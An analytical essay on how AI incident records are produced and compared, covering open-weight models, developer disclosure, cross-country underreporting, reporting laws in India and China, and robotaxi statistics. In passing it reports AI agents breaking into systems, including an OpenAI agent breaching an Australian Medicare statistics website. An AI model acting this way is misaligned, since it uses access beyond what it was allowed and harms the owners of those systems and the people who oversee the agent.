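Incident records are harder to interpret for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The maker of a closed model stores conversations on its own servers and can search them afterwards, as Anthropic did. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, it runs on that person's computers and its maker receives no record of the conversations. Users can also retrain the model, remove its safeguards and rename it, so a victim who traces an attack to "an AI agent" may have no way to tell whose model it was. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people.

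Suppose a developer's model handles 100 million sessions a year. One per cent of them run on the developer's own service, where it would record a fifth of incidents. The rest run elsewhere, where one incident in 10,000 is recorded under the developer's name. The overall probability of recording an incident is about 0.21%, which gives an effective exposure of 210,000 sessions. After a year with no recorded incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate is 14 per million sessions. For the same use, a closed developer that recorded a fifth of all its incidents would have an upper bound of 0.15 per million.

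Even the figure of 14 is generous, because nearly all of the effective exposure comes from the developer's own service, where its safeguards are in place. The year's record without incidents is almost no evidence about copies whose users have removed the safeguards.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a closed one. They can rerun the same frozen version as often as they like, without the developer's permission or knowledge. A buyer comparing an open-weight model with a closed one should therefore rely mainly on tests of both and give the incident records little weight.

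### Punishing disclosure and ignoring safety

On 7 August, two days after Meta's disclosure, a US senator wrote to the company that the disclosure "raises fundamental questions" about its safeguards, its containment and how it detects problems (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The questions are reasonable, but Google also knew by then about its own three break-ins and had not told the public, so a senator had no reason to send it the same letter. If buyers, raters and politicians respond only to what companies publish, a developer that searches its files can expect trouble that a developer that searches less would avoid.

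Reporting an incident late can also hurt a developer, but only if somebody finds out. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised.

Ignoring clean records altogether is unfair to a developer whose models fail less often, because such a developer would have a long, well-searched record without incidents. If buyers treat that record the same as one nobody has searched, the developer gains no customers by making its models safer. It also has less reason to search for incidents, since finding none would earn it no credit and finding any would count against it.

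Buyers can avoid both mistakes by giving developers credit for searching and then judging what they found. A developer that searched well and found nothing should rank above one that searched equally well over equal use and found three incidents. A developer that never searched has no result to judge, and the most sensible guess is that it resembles its competitors. In August, that would have meant assuming that a customer of Irregular that hadn't searched had probably had the same trouble as the other customers.

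Some developers would run easy searches to earn the credit, so the quality of the search needs an outside check. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Auditors could plant test cases in the files and publish how many the developer found.

### What a fair comparison needs

A developer would have to publish five things with its incident count, each of which rules out one way a bad record could look good.

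- **Runs or uses.** The developer should give the number for each model version. Anthropic published its 141,006. The public statements of the other three gave no equivalent.
- **The share reviewed.** A developer with a million runs that searched 10,000 of them has a record of 10,000 runs.
- **The sensitivity of the review.** Anthropic's July search missed one of the four incidents it is now known to have had.
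- **The definition.** Anthropic's first three incidents were three by organisation, six by run and one by underlying fault. If one developer counts runs and another counts faults, the first will look worse for no good reason.
- **The time to disclosure.** This needs two figures, because the delay before discovery and the delay before publication have different causes. Anthropic and OpenAI each went public six days after learning of their incidents with Irregular, and Google took about seven weeks. But Anthropic's January incident took more than seven months to become public, longer than Google's from May, because the company didn't find it until August.

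Here is what the first three would do for three invented developers that use the same definition and publish everything they find:

| | Developer X | Developer Y | Developer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200,000 | 3 million | 5 million |
| Share reviewed | 50% | 100% | Not published |
| Sensitivity of the review | 80% | 60% | Not published |
| Incidents found | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Effective exposure | 80,000 runs | 1.8 million runs | Unknown |
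| 95% upper bound per million runs | 38 | 16 | None |

A buyer who needs to be confident that the rate is below 20 per million can accept only Y, the developer with 20 incidents. X may well be safer than Y. If X reviewed the other half of its runs equally well and found nothing, its bound would fall to 19 per million, and it would meet the buyer's standard without running another test.

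## Comparing countries

A developer could clear up most doubts about its record by publishing five numbers. Nobody can do that for a country, because its record comes from thousands of companies, newspapers, courts and officials, all with their own reasons to report incidents or not report them.

The expected number of recorded incidents is failure rate × exposure × recording probability. Countries differ in many ways besides how safe their AI is, and each difference changes at least one of these terms. Exposure depends on how many people use AI. What they use it for determines which failures can happen, since a country whose hospitals use no AI can't have an AI accident in a hospital. The language they use it in can affect the failure rate, because models tend to make more mistakes in languages that were rare in their training data.

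The other differences mostly affect the probability that an incident is recorded. A censored newspaper prints fewer failures, and a database editor may be unable to read the ones it prints. Reporting laws reveal incidents that companies would rather keep quiet, but only those above the reporting threshold. Lawsuits help because the company has to hand over documents that show what went wrong, and much of the court file is public. Mengesha and colleagues give a moderate chance of entering a database to both algorithmic bias cases that reach court and terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security.

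### Injuries and deaths at work

European employers must notify the authorities of accidents at work. According to Eurostat's *Accidents at work statistics* (2023), Romania and Bulgaria recorded fewer than 100 non-fatal accidents per 100,000 workers in 2021, while Denmark and France recorded more than 2,500. Romania's non-fatal accident rate was among the lowest in Europe, but its death rate was over 3 per 100,000 workers, against an EU average of 1.76.

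Eurostat suspects underreporting, since it is much harder to avoid reporting a death than a broken wrist. Financial incentives probably explain much of it. In countries with special accident insurance, such as France, victims receive significant compensation for reported accidents. Köllő and Sinka-Grósz explain that in most of Eastern Europe, victims rely on general social security and may claim compensation from their employer, which gives the employer a reason not to report.

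EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational accidents and their insurance in Europe, used deaths to estimate how many non-fatal accidents go unrecorded. According to its *New estimates of the phenomenon of under-reporting of accidents at work* (2024), nine western European countries recorded an average of 1,422 non-fatal accidents for each death from 2015 to 2019. Romania had 217 deaths in 2019 in the sectors studied, so at that ratio it would have had about 309,000 non-fatal accidents. It recorded 4,393, or 1.4% of that number.

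EUROGIP's other method uses the EU's Labour Force Survey, which in 2020 asked people whether they had had an accident at work in the past 12 months. Dividing the official accident rate by the survey's rate gives another estimate of the share of accidents that are reported.

| Country | Non-fatal accidents recorded, 2019 | Deaths, 2019 | Non-fatal accidents per death | Share reported, from deaths | Share reported, from the survey |
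|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 4,393 | 217 | 20 | 1% | 29% |
| Lithuania | 4,047 | 37 | 109 | 8% | 90% |
| Norway | 5,922 | 32 | 185 | 13% | 33% |
| Poland | 64,611 | 171 | 378 | 27% | 42% |
| Germany | 743,331 | 397 | 1,872 | 100% | 142% |

(EUROGIP caps the figures from deaths at 100%. A survey figure above 100% means that the authorities recorded more accidents than the survey found.)

Both methods put Romania near the bottom, but their estimates of the share it reports differ twentyfold. For Lithuania, one method suggests substantial underreporting and the other suggests little. I would not use either to rank countries with similar estimates.

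The death-based method, like the severity pyramid, assumes a fixed ratio between minor and serious events. But a country with a lot of mining and construction will have more deaths per sprained ankle even if its employers report everything. Countries also count deaths differently. The Netherlands records a fatal accident only if the victim dies the same day, and Germany only if the victim dies within 30 days. France includes deaths at work whose cause may have been purely medical. EUROGIP removed those with no identified link to the job, which made up about half of France's recorded workplace deaths in 2019. Without that correction, France's estimated reporting level would have been around 50% instead of 99%.

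The ratio can also change within one country. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, compared fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finland from 1977 to 1991 and found that they moved in opposite directions, significantly so in construction. They took this as support for the idea that the two have different causes, though they add that how accident statistics are produced also matters. A changing ratio is therefore a reason to look into reporting, but does not by itself show that reporting has changed.

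Very large gaps between countries are harder to explain by differences in industry. Bulgaria recorded 2,197 non-fatal accidents and 90 deaths in 2023, according to *Accidents at Work Claimed 90 Lives in Bulgaria in 2023*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. That is 24 non-fatal accidents per death, while Eurostat gives 856 for the EU as a whole. Bulgaria's mix of industries would have to be extraordinarily deadly to account for a 35-fold difference.

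### Deaths on the road

Deaths are a useful anchor only if countries count them, and on the roads many don't. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its own estimates beside the figures that governments report. *World Health Organization’s estimates of death related to road traffic crashes*, a paper on the discrepancies, lists both sets from the WHO's 2018 report:

| Country | Deaths the government reported | Deaths the WHO estimated | Share reported |
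|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 15,932 | 16,426 | 97% |
| Viet Nam | 8,417 | 24,970 | 34% |
| China | 58,022 | 256,180 | 23% |
| Nigeria | 5,053 | 39,802 | 13% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Many police forces count only people who die at the scene or within 30 days, while the WHO counts everyone who dies of a crash, however long it takes. The WHO uses countries' own death registers where these are good enough. For other countries, it estimates deaths with a statistical model based on factors such as income, traffic, road laws and access to health care.

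A prediction of that kind can't show that a country is unusually safe. If a poor country's drivers were much more careful than its income and laws suggest, the model would still predict many deaths, and the gap between predicted and recorded deaths would look like underreporting. The WHO paper says that the errors could be in the death registers, the model or both.

*Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China* cites a check on China's figures that doesn't depend on the WHO, a study in which police figures were about 50% below the health department's. If the police figure in the WHO's report missed half of all deaths, the true number would be about 116,000, less than half the WHO's estimate. China's police clearly miss a great many road deaths, but the number they miss is very uncertain.

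Linking records of individual deaths gives firmer numbers. Researchers in Zambia matched police, hospital and civil registration records of road deaths in Lusaka Province for 2020, then used capture-recapture to estimate how many deaths were missing from all three. By their estimate, police records captured about 19% of deaths, hospital records 12% and the civil register 14%. The three together captured 37%.

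### Which countries' AI incidents get recorded

Public AI incident databases have no such second register, and most of them rely on English-language news. The OECD's news source processes English-language articles. When the AI Incident Database published its first taxonomy, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* warned that the database was English-only and that its contributors were largely in the English-speaking world. Little had changed by 2025, when *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of how organisations respond to AI harms, described the database's sources as almost exclusively English-language media. It added that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press are ever submitted.

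English-language news coverage of AI is very uneven across countries. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed 42,853 news articles about AI, collected with English keywords such as "chatbot" and "deepfake". India accounted for 4,957 of them, the Philippines for 1,230, China for 549 and Singapore for 468. Singapore had about 200 times as many articles per inhabitant as China, a gap that differences in AI use could not plausibly explain. An incident database built from the same articles would have the same bias, and an incident in China would need to be far more dramatic than one in Singapore to be included.

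Incidents reported in other languages do reach incident databases when an international news agency covers them. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Reuters covered the case, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* uses it as a worked example. It is unknown how many similar cases appeared only in the local press, but the editor who searched Kosovo's newspapers found at least 15 incidents that were not in the AI Incident Database.

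Incidents are hard even to count by country. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) tabulates AIAAIC's incidents by location and lists 26 under "USA; Global" and 21 under just "Global". A chatbot that causes harm worldwide has no obvious country, and an analyst who assigns it to its maker's home country will make the United States look worse than the places where the harm happened.

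Counts by country from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are hard to find, and neither database appears to publish them beside figures for how much AI each country uses. Without usage figures, no one can calculate an upper bound on a country's incident rate, and a minister whose country has three entries can't tell whether three is few. If the country's press doesn't publish in English, even an empty record should hardly change the minister's opinion of how often incidents happen there.

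### Duties to report in India and China

India has an enormous number of AI users and a large English-language press, but no general AI law. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, reviewed India's telecoms, cybersecurity and data-protection rules and found that they cover attacks and data breaches. A phone company whose AI spam filter blocked thousands of legitimate calls would probably have nothing to report, because the failure involved neither. Agarwal and Nene propose requiring telecoms companies to report high-risk AI failures to a designated government body. If India did that, its official count of AI incidents would rise from zero even if its AI stayed the same.

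China differs because its rules are strict. In 2024, Dixon and Frase listed it with the EU, Brazil and Canada among the jurisdictions that had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Illegal content includes material that the state considers a threat to national unity or the socialist system. A provider would therefore plainly have to report a chatbot that questioned the Communist Party's rule, but it is less clear that it would have to report one that gave mistaken medical advice. If China published its totals, they would measure something rather different from Europe's.

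China's broader rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Ordinary network operators have four hours to report an incident above a set severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules cover software faults as well as attacks, so they could apply if an AI agent deleted a large company's data. California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents.

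These reports go to officials, and neither set of rules creates a public register. The probability that an incident is recorded therefore depends on whose record is used. China's internet regulator may well know about a larger share of serious incidents than its American counterparts do. But a Chinese law that requires incidents to be reported without making the reports public adds nothing to the record available to readers abroad.

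The Chinese public mostly gets enforcement totals and the occasional case too big to keep quiet. In June 2025 the regulator announced that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed some 960,000 pieces of content. Those totals measure how much enforcement officials did, so lax enforcement would lower them and make a year look safe. In March 2025, three people died in Anhui province when a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance hit an expressway barrier. Xiaomi confirmed the crash and the Chinese press covered it widely. A lack of reported deaths in China is thus better evidence than a lack of reported data leaks, though nobody has measured how much better.

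### Robotaxis in China and the United States

Robotaxis are one of the few AI products that both countries use on a large scale and whose use is measured in miles. Baidu said in November 2025 that its Apollo Go cars had driven more than 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel. It reported about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles.

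The right American figure to compare with Apollo Go's airbag rate is Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed, over driverless miles only. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, but comparing Apollo Go's rate with that figure doesn't show that Apollo Go is eight times as safe, because most crashes that a driver would report to the police don't set off an airbag. Waymo counts a crash if an airbag goes off in any vehicle involved. If Baidu counts only the airbags in its own cars, its rate will be too low even for a comparison with Waymo's airbag rate.

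An airbag rate can also miss alarming failures. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, though the passenger was unhurt. Bystanders' photographs and videos made the incident public, but Baidu's airbag count would include it only if an airbag went off.

A record without deaths would still be weak evidence of safety. The 87 million miles are less than a third of the 275 million in the RAND calculation, and a fleet as deadly as American drivers would have a 39% chance of covering them without a death. A Chinese benchmark might be fairer, but China's road death toll is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

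Reported distances can also combine driverless and supervised driving. Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, reported 33.5 million kilometres of autonomous driving when it sold shares in New York in 2024, but only 3.9 million were driverless. In the rest, a human supervisor could prevent crashes. If no crashes of a given kind occurred over the driverless distance, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.2 per million miles. Using the full distance would make it appear to be 0.14.

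The bigger difference is who can check a company's claims. American regulators publish individual crash reports, so the insurers' researchers could decide for themselves which crashes counted. Under Chinese transport guidelines from December 2023, operators should store data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash and send key driving data to the local transport authorities. City officials can therefore check Baidu's claims in some detail, but no Chinese regulator was publishing crash reports like the American ones when Baidu gave its figures. Baidu and Pony.ai have shares listed in New York, so American securities law gives them a reason not to make false claims, though it doesn't require them to list their crashes.

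Outsiders have less reason to rely on Apollo Go's published numbers than on Waymo's, but those numbers could all be correct. None of this suggests that Apollo Go is less safe.

### None against forty

Suppose one country has no recorded AI incidents in a year and another has forty. The first has state-run newspapers, little litigation and a language that few editors of incident databases read. The second has a free press, busy courts and news in English. In both, AI products harm one user in 1,000 that year, for instance by giving advice that costs them money.

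| | Quiet country | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 40 million |
| Users harmed | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of those cases that someone traces to AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Share of traced cases that the press or a court makes public | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 |
| Share of public cases that reach the database | 1 in 25 | 1 in 5 |
| Expected entries | 0.2 | 40 |

The country with 0.2 expected entries has an 82% chance of recording no incidents. Use accounts for only a factor of 4 in the gap between the countries. The other factor of 50 comes from three differences in recording, none larger than fivefold.

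A minister in the quiet country could explain the same zero by saying that its AI is 50 times safer than the open country's and its recording just as good. Then 200 people would have suffered harm, one case in 1,000 would have reached the database, and the expected number of entries would again be 0.2. Studying the database could not show which explanation is right.

Asking a random sample of users whether they have been harmed would help show whether the quiet country's AI is as risky as the open country's. If it is, about five people in a survey of 5,000 would report harm, and there would be less than a 1% chance of finding nobody. If the minister is right, there is a 90% chance of finding nobody. The survey works because it doesn't depend on newspapers, courts or database editors.

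Survey questions should be about the harm, such as money lost after following an app's advice, since many victims won't know that AI was involved. People in a secretive country may also be wary of answering. Survey results can be imprecise too, as when EUROGIP's survey-based estimate of Norway's accident reporting level fell from 124% to 33% between two rounds. An error of that size would hide a twofold difference in safety between countries but not a fiftyfold one.

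Surveys can't detect harms that affect one user in a million. For deaths, a country could do what Zambia did and match separate records, such as coroners' files, insurance claims and police reports. The people who keep at least two of these records would first have to start noting whether an AI system was involved.
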